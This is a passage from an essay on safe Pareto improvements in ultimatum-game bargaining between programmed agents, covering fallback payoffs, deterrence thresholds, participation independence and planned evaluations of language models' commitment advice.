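A surrogate goal protects Bob because Alice's threat destroys something that would otherwise have survived. If she burns her own 500 dollars instead, his money is safe. A refusal in the ultimatum game destroys only the deal, and replacing the refusal with a harmless act doesn't produce a deal. Suppose the proposer's agent minded the responder tearing up a piece of paper as much as losing the deal. The responder could then tear up the paper instead of refusing, but they would still disagree about how to divide the 10 dollars.

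The guarantee that DiGiovanni and colleagues prove doesn't help here either. Any split of 10 dollars is efficient, including 10–0 and 0–10, so the lowest payoff each player gets in an efficient outcome is 0, which is what both already get when the responder refuses.

To recover the money, the agents would have to change the procedure so that a refusal no longer leaves both with nothing. For example, when they clash, the smart contract could toss a coin to choose between the two demands. If the proposer insists on 9–1 and the responder on 5–5, the proposer gets $7 on average and the responder $3. This is a safe Pareto improvement as long as the demands stay the same.

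But a proposer that knows about the coin toss may raise its demand, because the toss prevents the loss that had deterred greedy demands. Demanding 9 dollars from a firm responder now gets the proposer 7 on average, while a fair offer would get it only 5. The responder averages 3 dollars instead of the 5 it would have received from a fair offer.

A smaller fallback weakens deterrence less. Suppose the proposer gets f dollars after a refusal. Offering 1 dollar is then worth 9(1 − q) + fq, where q is the chance of a refusal, and a fair offer is better only if

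q > 4 / (9 − f).

If the proposer gets nothing after a refusal, the responder has to refuse more than 44 percent of the time to make the fair offer better for the proposer. That threshold rises to half if the proposer gets 1 dollar after a refusal, and to two thirds at 3 dollars. At 5 dollars, even certain refusal doesn't make the fair offer better.

A responder can therefore safely offer a fallback only to proposers that don't demand more because of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition participation independence, meaning that an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part in the safe Pareto improvement. A responder that can read the proposer's program can test for this by checking what the program would demand from an otherwise identical responder that offered no fallback.

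The proposer's owner may still have written a higher demand into the program because the owner expected most responders to offer a fallback. The program would then demand 9 dollars from everyone and pass the check. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the agent to make the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. This is much harder to verify because it depends on what program the owner would have written in that case. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

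A hasty commitment can also rule out a fallback. Firm, the program that refuses anything below 5 dollars, has no instruction to renegotiate, and an owner who can't change the program can't add one after a clash. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes plans to test whether language models recommend such commitments without considering what they rule out.
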